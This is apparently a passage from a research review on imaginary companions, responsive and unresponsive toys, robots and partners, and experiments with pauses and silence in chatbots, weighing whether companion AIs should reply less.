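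Drinkwater, Dagnall and colleagues (2022) reached a similar conclusion in *Structural Relationships Among Mental Boundaries, Childhood Imaginary Companions, Creative Experiences*, using questionnaires completed by 389 adults. A statistical model in which creativity led to imaginary companions fitted the answers better than rival models. But the adults answered everything at one time and from memory, so the better fit cannot establish which came first in childhood.

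Davis and colleagues give one argument for the opposite order. In their study of private speech, mothers who knew about their children's companions said they had existed for 25 months on average, so many had probably arrived before the children's private speech peaked. Yet half the mothers of children with companions didn't know about them and so couldn't date them. Influence could also run both ways, with imaginative children inventing companions and then getting better at imagining by playing with them.

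Yamaguchi and Moriguchi (2022), in *Did Children Interact With Their Personified Objects During the COVID-19 Pandemic?*, surveyed 560 Japanese parents in September 2019 and another 560 in April 2020, when children's attendance at school or nursery had dropped from about four days a week to less than one. The odds that a child had a toy with an imagined personality were twice as high in the second survey. But the number of children who had acquired such a toy in the previous six months barely changed, from 19 to 21, and invisible friends became no more common. Children may have gone back to old companions out of boredom, or parents stuck at home may have noticed toys they had previously missed. In both cases, losing most of their playmates for some weeks did not lead many children to invent new ones. Similarly, people whose companion AI responds less might not start to imagine its replies.

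### Teaching nine children to invent a friend

To find out whether imaginary companions improve children's abilities, researchers would have to get randomly chosen children to invent one and compare them with the rest. Davis, King and colleagues (2022), in *When my mummy and daddy aren't looking at me*, tested whether children can be prompted to invent one. They recruited nine children aged about four to six at an English primary school, whose parents said they had never had an imaginary companion.

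The group met a researcher in the school library. At the first meeting, each child made up a companion and gave it some traits. Four weeks later, the children introduced their companions to one another and drew them. At eight weeks they talked to their companions on a plastic mobile phone, and at twelve weeks they played with them using a box of invisible toys. All nine children then said they had a companion. Six months later, seven still did, one had stopped, and one had moved away but apparently still had hers.

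In interviews, children described the taught companions much as nine other children described companions they had invented unprompted. One girl's companion woke her at half past two in the morning. Another girl had a rainbow-coloured horse with an ice cream cone on its head, which taught her phonics and helped with her maths when her parents weren't looking. Six of the nine taught companions were animals or fantasy creatures, while most of those invented unprompted were human. The researchers attributed this to the first session, in which they had offered animals as an option and the children had heard one another's choices.

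Most of the children kept up the play long after the sessions ended, which shows that a proper trial would be feasible. But the study cannot show that the play did them any good, because Davis and colleagues had no comparison group of children who did something else and reported no gains in any skill. They also relied on what the children told the same researcher who had encouraged them to invent a friend, and did not ask parents whether the play went on at home. And the children began imagining because an adult asked them to, like the boy in the bath whose mother asked for tea.

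### Who writes the replies

Imaginary companions answer the children who invent them, often at once. When Taylor and Mottweiler's team asked children how they got their friends to show up, a five-year-old girl said she called George in her imagination and "he just says 'coming'". Japanese parents whom Yamaguchi and Moriguchi surveyed before the pandemic rated how much their children behaved as if listening to their toys at an average of 4.58 out of 5. *The role of imaginary companion in the life of only children*, a study of 34 children without siblings, describes companions that hold conversations, give guidance on good and bad behaviour and help with feelings.

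Many adults who had an imaginary friend remember hearing its voice. Fernyhough, Watson and colleagues surveyed 1,472 people for *Imaginary Companions, Inner Speech, and Auditory Verbal Hallucinations* (2019), and 41% had had an imaginary friend while growing up. Among those who had ever had one, only 31% said they had never heard its voice. The researchers recruited through a newspaper and a book festival, so imaginative readers are probably overrepresented in the sample.

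Imaginary companions aren't always agreeable. Taylor and Mottweiler heard about friends who were bossy and argumentative, refused to share, and came and went as they pleased. One child complained that hers "puts yogurt in my hair". In the survey by Fernyhough and colleagues, 38% of those who had had a companion said it sometimes acted of its own accord. *From Phenomenology to Neurophysiological Understanding of Hallucinations in Children and Adolescents* (Jardri, Bartels-Velthuis and colleagues, 2014) mentions "noncompliant imaginary companions", which resist the child's control.

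Some imaginary companions are available only at certain times. Nobby, an invisible businessman aged 160, visited one child between business trips whenever the child wanted to "talk things over". A girl in the teaching study met her companion at about ten past nine, a time that the companion's imaginary parents had chosen. A companion AI with set hours would be similar, except that the company would impose the limits, whereas these children invented the reasons for them.

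Children nearly always know that their imaginary companions are made up. Taylor and Mottweiler reviewed interviews with 86 children who had invisible friends and found no sign of confusion in 83. One child said of a companion, "I can pretend he's whatever I want him to be". In *A Developmental Investigation of Children's Imaginary Companions*, Taylor, Cartwright and Carlson (1993) interviewed four-year-olds twice, about seven months apart, and found that the children described imaginary companions as consistently as they described real friends.

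If imaginary companions help children develop, the most likely reason is that the child decides what both of them say and do. For her imaginary companion George to refuse to come, a girl must think of something he might want to do instead, and then decide how to answer him. This takes imagination, some grasp of another point of view and a conversation in her own head, which are roughly the abilities that the studies link with imaginary companions. A silent toy lets a child do this but doesn't make her do it, and a child who rubs a cloth nappy against her cheek may not be doing it at all.

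The evidence for this explanation is indirect. None of these studies tested whether children who supplied more of the dialogue later improved. The one count that included talk on behalf of toys did not differ reliably between children with and without companions. Experiments that give children either a robot dog or a stuffed dog come closer to testing what happens when the toy supplies part of the interaction.

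If the explanation is right, pacing alone would achieve little, because a companion AI that waits twenty seconds before giving its usual answer still writes the reply. Deferral leaves more of the writing to the user, as ELIZA's questions did. If someone who misses her grandmother asks a chatbot to play the grandmother, it could write a page of kindly advice. It could instead ask, without any delay, what her grandmother would have said, leaving her to write that part herself.

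## Experiments comparing responsive and unresponsive toys, robots and people

### A robot dog and a stuffed dog

*Robotic Pets in the Lives of Preschool Children* (Kahn, Friedman and colleagues, 2004) compared how 80 children aged roughly three to six played with a plush dog and Sony's robot dog AIBO in 2001 and 2002. Both dogs were black and about the same size, but AIBO walked about, looked for a ball and moved when a child touched it. Each child spent time with both dogs in a session of about 45 minutes, and the researchers varied which came first. After two or three minutes of free play, an interviewer asked questions about the dog while the child kept playing. The researchers then used video recordings to count what the children did.

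| What the children did | Robot dog | Stuffed dog |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get a response from it | 683 | 180 |
| Brought it to life themselves, by moving it or speaking for it | 20 | 207 |
| Showed it affection | 294 | 310 |
| Explored it | 221 | 150 |
| Startled or shied away from it | 143 | 1 |
| Hit it, threw it or handled it roughly | 39 | 184 |

Children made the stuffed dog act as if it were alive about ten times as often as they did the robot, AIBO. One child threw a toy, called "Go get it!" and then hopped the stuffed dog across to fetch it. Children tried to get a response from AIBO more often than from the stuffed dog. When the robot was searching for its ball, one child put the ball in front of it and said "Kick it!". The paper also gives the number of attempts to get a response from AIBO as 668, and its categories add up to slightly more than its totals, but the differences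 between the robot and the stuffed dog are far too large for this to matter.

This experiment supports Turkle's claim that a toy that responds takes over the child's part in play more directly than any other here. Friedman drew a similar conclusion in the University of Washington's account of the research, saying that children have a rich fantasy life with stuffed animals, while AIBO's behaviour prompts "real social rapport".

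But the children did more with AIBO overall, and about half of what they did was an attempt to get it to respond. Directing a robot and working out what it will do next also takes some skill, though a different skill from inventing both sides of a game. The researchers did not follow the children to see what they learned from either kind of play.

The two dogs also differed in ways other than responsiveness. A child has little reason to hop a dog across the floor if it can walk, and a hard machine is less inviting to throw than a plush toy. AIBO was also new to most preschoolers, and they had only one session with it, so we can't tell whether they would have started making up stories about it once the novelty wore off. Some of the interviewer's questions may have prompted pretend play too. With half the children, the interviewer put down a dog toy and asked whether the dog would try to get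 it. The obvious way to make a stuffed dog do that is to move it.

When the interviewer asked about the dogs directly, the children's answers barely differed between the two. About two-thirds of the answers credited each dog with thoughts or feelings. On questions about friendship, such as whether the child would want to be with the dog when sad, 82% of answers about the stuffed dog were favourable, compared with 76% for AIBO, which the researchers treated as no difference. The children were also about equally affectionate towards both. In a short session, the stuffed dog's lack of any response did not make the children see it as less of a friend, but they had no reason to expect a response from it.

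### Toys that make noise and toys that talk

A toy that makes sounds may also replace some of what a parent would say to a baby. *Association of the type of toy used during play* (Sosa, 2016) compared electronic toys, traditional toys and books in fifteen-minute play sessions at home with 26 parents and their babies, aged 10 to 16 months. Parents spoke about 40 words a minute with the electronic toys, 56 with the traditional toys and 67 with the books. With electronic toys, there were also fewer back-and-forth exchanges, and parents responded less often to their babies' sounds. The babies vocalised 2.9 times a minute with electronic toys and 3.9 times with books.

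Sosa recommends discouraging play with electronic toys, which goes rather far for a study that measured talk during play but not the babies' later language. But the same parents used all three kinds of toy, so the difference can't come from some parents being more talkative. According to Northern Arizona University's *Trading electronics for traditional toys and books may boost early language development*, Sosa considers a parent's responsiveness during play one of the most important influences on a child's early language. If so, the electronic toys gave the babies lights and sounds in place of some of the parental responses that matter for their language.

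AI toys can hold a conversation, so they might replace some of the missing words, but the ones researchers have watched are poor at pretending. The University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* (2026) describes a study in which researchers filmed 14 young children at London children's centres with Gabbo, a generative AI soft toy from the company Curio. When a three-year-old offered Gabbo an imaginary present, it replied "I can't open the present" and changed the subject. When another three-year-old said "I'm sad", the toy misheard and said it was a happy little bot.

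*A super-duper awesome pet*, which also studied three- to five-year-olds with a generative AI toy, adds that children wanted to include other people in their play and that the toy handled this poorly too. It used similar play sessions, drawing and interviews with children and parents, and may well describe the same children, so it is safer not to count it as separate confirmation.

With a stuffed animal, the child could have opened the present on the toy's behalf and decided what was inside. Gabbo's answer contradicted the game, which was worse than silence. A better model could fairly easily have the toy gasp and ask whether it was a hat. The harder problem would come if the toy pretended so fluently that it also made up what was in the present and what happened next. *Understanding Parents' Complex Views of AI for Children's Pretend Play* (2026) points out that conventional digital toys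 usually choose from a fixed set of responses, whereas generative AI can make up new story content as the child plays. Brookings' *Why AI toys shouldn't make the list this holiday season* (2026) offers the rule of thumb that a good toy is "90% kid and 10% toy". Nobody has tested that ratio, but it describes well the worry that a toy will do too much of the child's imagining.

Children still pretend with toys that answer. Shah and Murphy-Reuter describe two children who named their AI toy Gremmy, tied a bow round its ear and put it in a doll's bed beside the stuffed animals, as they might have done with a teddy.

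Older children can also make up much of a toy's character themselves. In *If My Toy Could Talk* (Xiao, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026), 76 American children aged seven to nine each chose a familiar toy, gave it a job, a personality and rules, and then talked to a chatbot that played it. The chatbot's replies gave one child more to play with. The child had decided that a toy shark worked at the Krusty Krab, the burger restaurant in *SpongeBob SquarePants*, and asked it for a burger. After the shark replied with a joke about one, the child asked where the boss was and whether the shark was off work yet.

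Of the 68 children whose messages the researchers analysed, 27 went on inventing while they talked, telling the toy new facts about itself, such as its name, its age or who its sister was. Some checked later whether it remembered. In 34 of the 36 episodes where a toy forgot or contradicted something a child had established, the child corrected it. A stuffed toy can't contradict its owner, so the owner never has to correct it in this way.

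About 61% of the children's messages were tests, such as asking the toy to multiply 16 by 17 or whether it could eat fried worms. The figure would probably be lower at home, because this was a summer school where lessons covered AI mistakes and teachers encouraged testing. The children also typed to a chatbot on a school computer, which is different from playing at home.

A stuffed animal also has the advantage of being quiet whenever the child wants. In *Toys that listen, talk, and play*, Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) watched eight children aged 6 to 11 with three of Curio's toys. A boy called Elias told his toy to go to bed, then asked if it could do so "for like two seconds". The toy recognised only the exact words "go to sleep", so it kept suggesting activities. Elias complained that it "didn't listen to me like 26 million times". The toys also steered children back to scripted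 activities or the company's app, which left less room for their own ideas. A toy that stopped when told to would respond less in one sense, but it would follow the child's instructions better.

### Listeners that respond

Adults with something to say prefer a listener that responds. In *What robots can teach us about intimacy*, Birnbaum, Mizrahi and colleagues (2016) asked 102 students in Israel to tell a small desktop robot about a current problem. The robot, Travis, had no face or voice. For a randomly chosen group, it turned towards the student, swayed gently and nodded, and after each part of the story a tablet displayed a sentence such as "You must have gone through a very difficult time". For the others, the robot kept still and the tablet only displayed a prompt for the next part. A hidden operator controlled the robot, but the students believed they were testing software that understood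 speech.

On a scale from 1 to 5, students rated the responsive robot at 3.23 for how much it had understood, accepted and cared about them, compared with 1.89 for the unresponsive one. They found it more sociable and more competent, and smiled and leaned towards it more. But they did not especially want its company when alone or under stress, rating this at 2.20 out of 5, compared with 1.79 for the unresponsive one.

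The students revealed about as much to the unresponsive robot as to the responsive one. They may have done so only because the researchers had asked them to talk about something personal. Still, a listener that barely responds can apparently get people to put a problem into words, at least for seven minutes.

The second experiment comes closer to measuring an effect that continues after the conversation. Another 74 students, all single, told the robot about a dating experience that had made them feel attractive, and again it either responded warmly or barely at all. They then had two minutes to introduce themselves on video to potential partners. Those who had talked to the responsive robot rated their appeal to those partners at 3.50 out of 5, compared with 3.06 for the others. This fits the idea that comfort gives people confidence they can use elsewhere. However, the students rated themselves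 a few minutes after the conversation, and the researchers did not report whether anyone watching the videos agreed with them.

Neither experiment included students who talked to no robot, or to something that obviously couldn't reply. The gap could therefore mean that the responsive robot encouraged people, the unresponsive one discouraged them, or both. Birnbaum and colleagues liken their unresponsive robot to a person giving someone "the cold shoulder", which makes it a much less neutral comparison than a blanket. Both versions of the robot waited for the student to finish each part before continuing, so the experiments provide little evidence about slow replies.

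A machine that responds to young children during reading can leave much of the thinking to them. In *Dialogue with a Conversational Agent Promotes Children's Story Comprehension via Enhancing Engagement* (2022), Xu, Aubele and colleagues randomly assigned 117 children aged three to six to hear a story from an adult or from a conversational agent, a program that talks with its user. The adult or agent either read the story without discussion or stopped to ask questions and respond to the answers. Children who were asked questions understood the story better and talked more about it, and these benefits were about the same with the agent as with the adult.

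An earlier trial with 90 children, *Same Benefits, Different Communication Patterns* (2021), also found that children understood a story as well after discussing it with an agent as with an adult. But they said more, used more varied words and stayed closer to the topic with the adult. They spoke more clearly to the agent, perhaps because they thought a machine would need it.

These agents use a form of deferral, but they also respond to the child's answer. A companion AI that asked "what do you think she meant?" and then ignored the reply would lack one of the two things that made the reading agents work. Stories are an easy case because a designer can prepare the right answers in advance, such as what the caterpillar ate on Thursday, which isn't possible for a quarrel between friends. The trials also measured how well children understood a story rather than comfort or friendship.

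### Partners who fall silent

The best-known experiment on a partner who stops responding is the still-face procedure, which Tronick, Als and colleagues introduced in *The Infant's Response to Entrapment between Contradictory Messages in Face-to-Face Interaction* (1978). A mother plays normally with her baby, who is a few months old, then keeps looking at the baby with a blank expression and does not react to anything the baby does. Babies typically try to get her to respond by smiling, making sounds or reaching out. When this fails, they look away and withdraw. In the version that later became standard, the mother resumes normal play after a few minutes.

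Many laboratories have repeated the procedure. Mesman, van IJzendoorn and Bakermans-Kranenburg (2009) pooled their results in *The Many Faces of the Still-Face Paradigm* and confirmed that babies smile less, look at their mother less and become more upset when she stops responding. Some of the effect remains after she starts responding again.

Babies seem to find a mother's unresponsive face harder to bear than her absence. *Effects of Maternal Unavailability on Mother-Infant Interactions* (Field, Vega-Lahr and colleagues, 1986) compared the still face with a brief separation from the mother and found the still face more stressful for four-month-olds. During the still face, the mother gives contradictory signals, because she looks straight at her baby as if she were about to play but doesn't respond. A baby whose mother has left doesn't get these mixed signals.

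None of this means that babies need perfect responses. Tronick reported in *Emotions and Emotional Communication in Infants* (1989) that even in ordinary play, mothers and babies are in step only about 30% of the time. For example, the baby may want to look away just as the mother leans in. Usually one of them adjusts within a few seconds, which Tronick called repair. Babies who had experienced more repair in normal play also tried harder to get their mother to respond again when her face went still. Tronick thought that repair teaches babies that their efforts can fix an interaction.

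This supports the view of both Shah and Murphy-Reuter that children learn from friction with other people. But it can't justify unresponsiveness by itself, because a mismatch is repaired only if somebody responds. The link between repair and persistence is also only a correlation. Naturally more persistent babies may get more repair in ordinary play because they keep trying.

Adults can also react badly when a partner stops including them, even if they have been told that the partner is a machine. In the computer game Cyberball, a participant tosses a virtual ball with two or more players controlled by a program. Excluded participants get the ball once or twice at the start, and then the other players throw it only to each other. Zadro, Williams and Richardson (2004), in *How Low Can You Go?*, told some participants that they were playing with people and others that they were playing with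 a computer. Exclusion lowered participants' self-esteem and their sense of belonging, control and meaningful existence, and what they had been told made little difference. In a second experiment, exclusion hurt even when participants knew that the other players were following a script.

The immediate effect of being left out is very large by the standards of psychology. *The Ordinal Effects of Ostracism* (Hartgerink, van Beest and colleagues, 2015) combined 120 Cyberball studies and found an average difference of more than 1.4 standard deviations between excluded and included participants. The studies mostly measured the effect during the game or just after it, when the feeling is likely to be strongest.

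Cyberball is not a close match for a silent companion AI, however. The excluded player watches the others keep playing, whereas an app that closes for everyone at eleven isn't favoring other users. Cyberball players also don't learn why they are excluded or when it will end, but an app could show its users both. The finding that knowing a partner is a program doesn't reliably stop people from feeling rejected by it is more likely to apply to companion AIs.

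### An object that can't answer and a partner that stops

People expect different things from a blanket and a silent chatbot, even though both may produce no words. The preschoolers hugged the stuffed dog as often as AIBO and brought it to life themselves, and they lost nothing when it stayed silent. Each baby had been playing with its mother just before her face went blank. It had lost a partner who was still in front of it, and it tried to get her to start again.

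None of these experiments compared the two kinds of silence with the same people and the same object. Researchers could test the difference by giving some children an AI toy that had never spoken and others an identical toy that had talked to them for a week before going quiet. Present evidence suggests that the first group would invent more of the toy's side of the game, while the second would spend more time trying to make it talk.

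The sessions that Dangol and colleagues watched show signs of this. A girl called Nina asked her AI toy for a story and then told it to continue, but it either said nothing or asked what she would like to do today. She shook it, asked "Are you awake now?" and concluded, "Yeah, this thing does not work." At other times, children repeated their requests more loudly or banged the toy on the head. Afterwards, a boy called Joon drew his toy in water as a punishment because it "did not listen". Neither Nina nor Estelle, in Turkle's research, made up the rest of the conversation when the machine was silent. Nina thought her toy was broken, and Estelle thought the robot Kismet disliked her.

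These were technical failures, and a deliberate pause with a clear explanation might have gone better. But they are evidence against the last step of the argument for answering less, which is that withholding an answer restores the need to imagine one. A child who has heard a toy talk can try to restart it instead of imagining what it would say.

The infant findings need particular caution when applied to adults. A four-month-old depends on its mother for nearly everything and can't understand that she will respond again in two minutes. An adult can understand a notice about the silence, choose the quiet hours or ring a friend, so the same silence may be much less distressing. An adult who relies on a companion AI for most of their comfort may have fewer of these alternatives, but is still not as dependent as a baby. Adults can also mind silence for reasons babies can't, such as wondering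 whether they said something wrong or whether the company wants them to pay.

For software, the comparison between a mother who leaves and one who stays but goes blank may be more useful than the amount of distress in either case. An app that closes and shows when it will reopen is more like a mother who has left the room. An app that stays open, shows that it has received a message and doesn't reply is closer to the still face. If this analogy holds, users would find a clearly closed app easier to accept than an open one that ignored them.

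It also helps explain why Winnicott could value a quiet mother when a still-faced one is so upsetting. The baby in the experiment keeps asking for its mother and gets no answer, while Winnicott's child isn't asking for her. A companion AI that ignores a message from someone who is upset does nearly what Tronick asked the mothers to do.

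## Experiments with pauses and silence in chatbots

Counsellors sometimes go quiet when a client is upset, and the client can take this as a sign of attention. If a chatbot's silence worked the same way, it might not cause the distress that babies and adults feel when someone they are interacting with stops responding. Researchers have tried slowing chatbots down in several ways, and one team modelled its chatbot's pauses on those of counsellors.

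For decades, designers of computer systems tried to eliminate waiting. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes the old rules of thumb that a response within a tenth of a second feels instantaneous, one within a second keeps the user's train of thought going, and attention drifts after about ten seconds.

Chatbots fit these rules less well, because people are used to chatting with other people, who need time to read and type. *Faster is Not Always Better* (Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues, 2018) found that delays of varying length before its replies made a chatbot seem more human and left people more satisfied with the conversation. Later studies had mixed results on whether delays help. *Explaining the Wait* (Zhang, Tsiakas and Schneegass, 2024) suggests that this may be because users often see nothing on the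 screen to explain a delay.

### A chatbot that copies counsellors

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) began *Hear You in Silence* by studying ten YouTube videos of real or simulated counselling sessions, each 20 to 60 minutes long. Three researchers noted when the counsellor paused or answered at once, what the client had just said and how long any silence lasted. They sorted 289 such moments into five kinds of pacing.

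| Kind of pacing | What the client has just done | Length of the pause | Times observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflective silence | Described an experience or feeling, or hinted at wanting advice | 1–2 seconds, partway through the reply | 62 |
| Facilitative silence | Said something vague or contradictory, or trailed off | 2–3 seconds | 91 |
| Empathic silence | Voiced a fixed negative belief, sounded hopeless or was still caught up in the emotion of a story | 2–15 seconds | 46 |
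| Holding space | Repeatedly described something intensely painful | 3–16 seconds | 6 |
| Immediate response | Asked directly for information or advice | None | 84 |

The counsellors rarely stayed silent for long, and they answered at once in 29% of these moments. Several of the videos came from the same creator, so the timings may partly reflect one person's habits.

The chatbot handles each message in two steps. First, GPT-4o reads the message and the conversation so far, picks one of eight strategies, which subdivide the five kinds, and sets the length of the pause. It then writes a reply following the instructions for that strategy, and the program inserts the pause. One example in the instructions pairs "I just can't stop crying today" with holding space and an eight-second pause. The chatbot suggests a deep breath, then goes quiet before it continues. If someone writes that work is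 pretty good but "just a bit tiring sometimes", it waits about two and a half seconds and replies with something like "A bit tiring sometimes?".

A status line shows the user that the silence is deliberate. During an empathic silence it reads "Assistant is reflecting quietly", and during a facilitative one it reads "Waiting...". The researchers didn't show the name of the strategy because they thought this would make the chatbot seem mechanical. If the user does nothing for a minute, the chatbot sends a message such as "I'm still here if you want to continue."

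Two researchers later checked 426 of the chatbot's choices and agreed with 86% of them. The chatbot had chosen holding space only eight times and the long version of empathic silence only 15 times. The planned pause was six seconds or less for about 95% of replies, so the experiment provides evidence about brief hesitations but very little about long silences.

### Better ratings and longer conversations

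Jiang and colleagues randomly assigned 25 people to this chatbot and 25 to a version that replied as quickly as GPT-4o could. All were under 35, and most were students. Each participant read two invented situations, one about burnout at work and one about a partner who had grown distant, and discussed each with their assigned chatbot for at least ten minutes as if the problem were their own.

In both situations, people found the pausing chatbot more human-like, smoother and more interactive. When they talked about work, they also rated it a better listener (5.74 out of 7, compared with 5.05) and felt more strongly that it cared about them (5.45, compared with 4.73). These two differences were not statistically significant when they talked about the partner. The pauses did not significantly change how much people trusted the chatbot's competence in either situation.

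One participant asked a chatbot whether it was all right to check a partner's phone, and found its disapproval more convincing because the reply took longer. "If I reply slowly, it also means I am thinking carefully," the participant said. Jiang and colleagues think such signs of thought matter more for problems at work, where people want practical advice as well as comfort. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results, so it needs a separate test.

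Some of the questions were almost the same as "Did you like the pauses?" The interactivity score, for instance, came from one statement about whether the chatbot's "response pace was interactive". The human-likeness result is more informative because those questions did not mention pace.

People who talked to the chatbot that paused also used more emotional words, said "I" and "me" more often and took more turns. The effect on turns was by far the largest, although the paper doesn't give each group's average. The test statistics for these counts also don't match two groups of 25, so some chat logs may have been missing.

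Jiang and colleagues interpret the extra emotional words as deeper self-disclosure. But they counted the total number of such words, which may have risen because people talked for longer, even if each message was no more personal. The average message was only slightly longer, at 19.9 words compared with 18.2, and that difference was not statistically significant.

The pauses may not have caused the longer conversations, because the two versions also had different instructions about what to write. The version that paused was told to reflect people's words back to them, ask gentle questions and sometimes reply with only a few words. The other was told more generally to be supportive and encourage reflection. A reply like "A bit tiring sometimes?" almost forces the user to reply, and the message sent after a minute of inactivity may also have prompted some replies. The researchers checked that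 the two versions' replies were similar in meaning, but their automated measure mainly captures subject matter and may not distinguish advice from a question on the same topic.

A chatbot that responded less in two or three ways got higher ratings and kept people talking for longer. Designers therefore needn't expect short, well-placed pauses to make users less satisfied, but they can't assume that pauses will limit use. Participants compared the silences to a breath, a friend's pat and a tilt of the head, so the slower chatbot seemed more like a companion. A company could adopt this design just to increase engagement.

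None of these measures shows whether the pauses helped anyone develop. The researchers did not test whether participants calmed down, thought more clearly about the problem or coped better with a similar one later. No participant was dealing with a crisis of their own, and each used the chatbot only once.

### Changing only the delay

Tan and colleagues tested the effect of waiting more cleanly. They asked 240 people to complete three writing or advice tasks with GPT-4o, and randomly set the wait before each reply to 2, 9 or 20 seconds. The model and its instructions were the same for everyone.

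People who waited 2 seconds rated the replies at 5.76 out of 7 for thoughtfulness, while those who waited 9 or 20 seconds gave about 6.1. Those who waited 9 seconds found the replies most useful. The delay did not significantly affect how many messages people sent. This makes it more likely that the extra turns in the experiment by Jiang and colleagues came from the short replies and questions than from the silence. However, people drafting a slogan have less reason to linger than people talking about a relationship.

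Tan and colleagues also asked the 140 participants who noticed a delay how it had affected them. About 45% said it made little or no difference, and 31% thought the AI was thinking. Only five people, all with nine-second waits, described using the time, for example to plan their next question or reread the instructions.

This result counts against the idea that a pause gives users room to think for themselves. People were not specifically asked what they had done while waiting, so some may have used the time without mentioning it. About 9% said they had changed their approach, for instance by putting more into each message or double-checking the answers. But most people seem to have just waited, and some credited the AI with thinking.

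### When a pause looks like a fault

A chatbot has no face, so a user can't see whether it is reflecting or has stopped working. One participant in Jiang and colleagues' study found the slower replies irritating and wondered whether the system was malfunctioning. Another suspected the status line was an excuse for slow loading. A third thought an AI that delayed an answer it could give instantly "didn't even put in the effort". These participants took the pause to mean the opposite of what the researchers intended. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, 14% of those who noticed a delay suspected a technical problem, most often after the 20-second waits.

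Previous experience with chatbots probably affects how people react to pauses. Jiang and colleagues cite research in which delays had opposite effects on people who had used chatbots before and people who hadn't, and they suggest that users accustomed to fast replies may be less receptive to pauses. Most of their participants used chatbots every day and still liked the pauses on average. But all the participants came from East Asian cultural backgrounds, where silence can be a sign of respect or thoughtfulness, and people elsewhere may interpret the same pause as indifference.

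Preferences also vary among people using the same system. *PreCare* (2025) tested an AI assistant that helps people plan their future medical care. Some participants wanted "more delay time" before its responses, while others wanted shorter waits so that they could revise their thoughts more often. The researchers recommend letting users adjust the delay, and Jiang and colleagues also suggest a slider from "Efficient" to "Reflective". Such a setting would also let users know that the pauses were deliberate.

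Pauses are harder to use in speech. *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025) reviews research on robots and virtual characters, in which long delays caused discomfort and made people assume something had gone wrong. People considered it more appropriate for a system to fill a wait with "uh" or a short update than to leave it silent. Jiang and colleagues expect that people would often mistake three seconds of silence on a voice call for a bad connection. A voice companion may therefore have to make some sound to show that it is being quiet on purpose.

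### What silence does in psychotherapy

Therapists use much longer silences than people tolerate elsewhere. *Silence after narratives by patients in psychodynamic psychotherapy* puts the usual maximum silence in ordinary conversation at about one second, and researchers who study therapy typically ignore silences under three seconds.

For *Sounds of silence in psychotherapy* (2001), an interviewer replayed pauses from clients' latest sessions and asked what had been going on in their minds. The answers produced seven categories, which Knol, Koole and colleagues describe in three broader groups in *How Speakers Orient to the Notable Absence of Talk* (2020). In a productive silence, the client is feeling an emotion, reflecting or looking for the right words. In a neutral silence, the client may be trying to remember something. In an obstructive silence, according to *Clients' experiences of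 obstructive silence*, the client has become detached from the work of therapy, perhaps because they have disengaged or are preoccupied with the exchange with the therapist.

*Assessing silent processes in psychotherapy* (Frankel, Levitt et al., 2006) classified 1,503 silences across 90 sessions from the three most and three least successful cases in a project on therapy for depression. The successful cases had more emotional, expressive and reflective silences and fewer obstructive ones. The sample was only six clients, and someone who is already recovering may find it easier to use silence well. Still, the results suggest that the amount of silence matters less than what the client is doing during it.

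The therapist therefore has to work out what kind of silence it is. *Silences in Psychotherapy* (2023), a review of 33 studies, concludes that therapy goes better when therapists respond to the function of each silence. A chatbot has much less information to judge by. A user who has stopped typing may be thinking hard, crying or making tea, and Jiang and colleagues' chatbot would check in after a minute in all three cases.

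Silences in therapy also differ from a chatbot's pauses in who is expected to speak next. Knol and colleagues studied 74 silences in the therapy of one woman with depression. Before each one, the therapist murmured "mh mh", inviting her to go on, and then neither spoke for at least three seconds. One silence lasted 13 seconds, after she said she could see traits of her parents in herself. The therapist was waiting for her, and she could continue at any point.

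When a chatbot pauses, the user is waiting for its reply. To create the kind of silence the therapist did, a companion AI would have to acknowledge the user's message in a word or two and then wait, leaving the user free to write more or nothing at all. It would not need to pause before the acknowledgement. This is close to the quiet presence of the mother Winnicott describes.

*Therapist use of silence in therapy* (Hill, Thompson and Ladany, 2003) surveyed 81 therapists, who said they used silence mainly to help clients reflect, take responsibility and express feelings. They would generally use it with clients who were actively working on a problem, but not with very disturbed clients.

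Jiang and colleagues' chatbot does nearly the reverse, answering practical questions at once and pausing longest for the users in the most pain. Being in pain is not the same as being very disturbed in the therapists' sense, and counsellors in the videos did sometimes fall silent at such moments. But they did so only six times, five of them in one video. That is a weak basis for making the most upset users wait longest, and the researchers warn that someone in a crisis could take a long silence for abandonment.

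### Waiting for a person

People will wait much longer for a response when they expect it to come from a human. *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy* (Rubin et al., 2025) reports nine studies in which 6,282 participants received AI-written responses to emotional situations in their lives. The researchers told some participants that a person had written the response and others that an AI had. Those who believed a person had written it found it more empathic and supportive, and it made them feel better. These differences remained when the researchers varied the delay before the response.

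Participants could also choose between an immediate response from a chatbot and a later one from a human. Neuroscience News' *People Prefer Human Empathy, Even When AI Says the Same Thing* reports that some were willing to wait days or weeks for the human. Nautilus reports that 40% were willing to wait up to two years. That seems too long to wait for a response to a recent upset, so the answer probably reflects how highly people value human attention more than how long they would really wait. *AI-Generated Empathy*, a review of this research, also finds that people tend to prefer human empathy even when they have to wait for it.

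These findings don't support making a companion AI slower. The participants were willing to wait because they wanted a person to care about them, and a chatbot's answer doesn't come from a person even if it is delayed. Participants in the studies by Rubin and colleagues even rated a supposedly human response lower if they suspected AI had helped to write it. Users of a companion AI generally know that it is a chatbot, though pauses may make it seem more human for a while.

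People's choices also don't always match their ratings. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) describes four studies in which participants chose whether a human or an AI would respond, and received a response actually written by the one they chose. They chose humans more often, but when they chose AI, they rated its responses higher and felt more heard. In the first two studies, the human responses came from undergraduate research assistants, who wrote for imagined situations and had no relationship with the participants. A reply from a close friend might have done better.

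Companion AI users may differ from the participants in these studies, since they have already chosen to talk to an AI. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) found that AI's advantage over humans in short supportive chats came mainly from participants who already preferred AI. The AI's messages were no more empathic towards those who had chosen it than towards those who hadn't, so the difference was in how people experienced them. People with this preference might be less willing than most to wait for a human.

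## Experiments that withhold or delay help

The most rigorous tests of withholding or delaying help come from classrooms and decision-making tasks. In many of them, researchers take the AI away at the end and measure what people can do alone, a step missing from the experiments with pauses. The worry about lost practice applies to a companion that writes a user's apology as much as to a chatbot that solves a student's equation.

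But equations have right answers, and people rarely use a maths tutor because they are lonely. Getting a hint delays a student by a few minutes, but someone who is upset may feel brushed off if the reply is a question. These experiments are therefore a better guide to how a companion should help with a difficult message than to how it should comfort someone.

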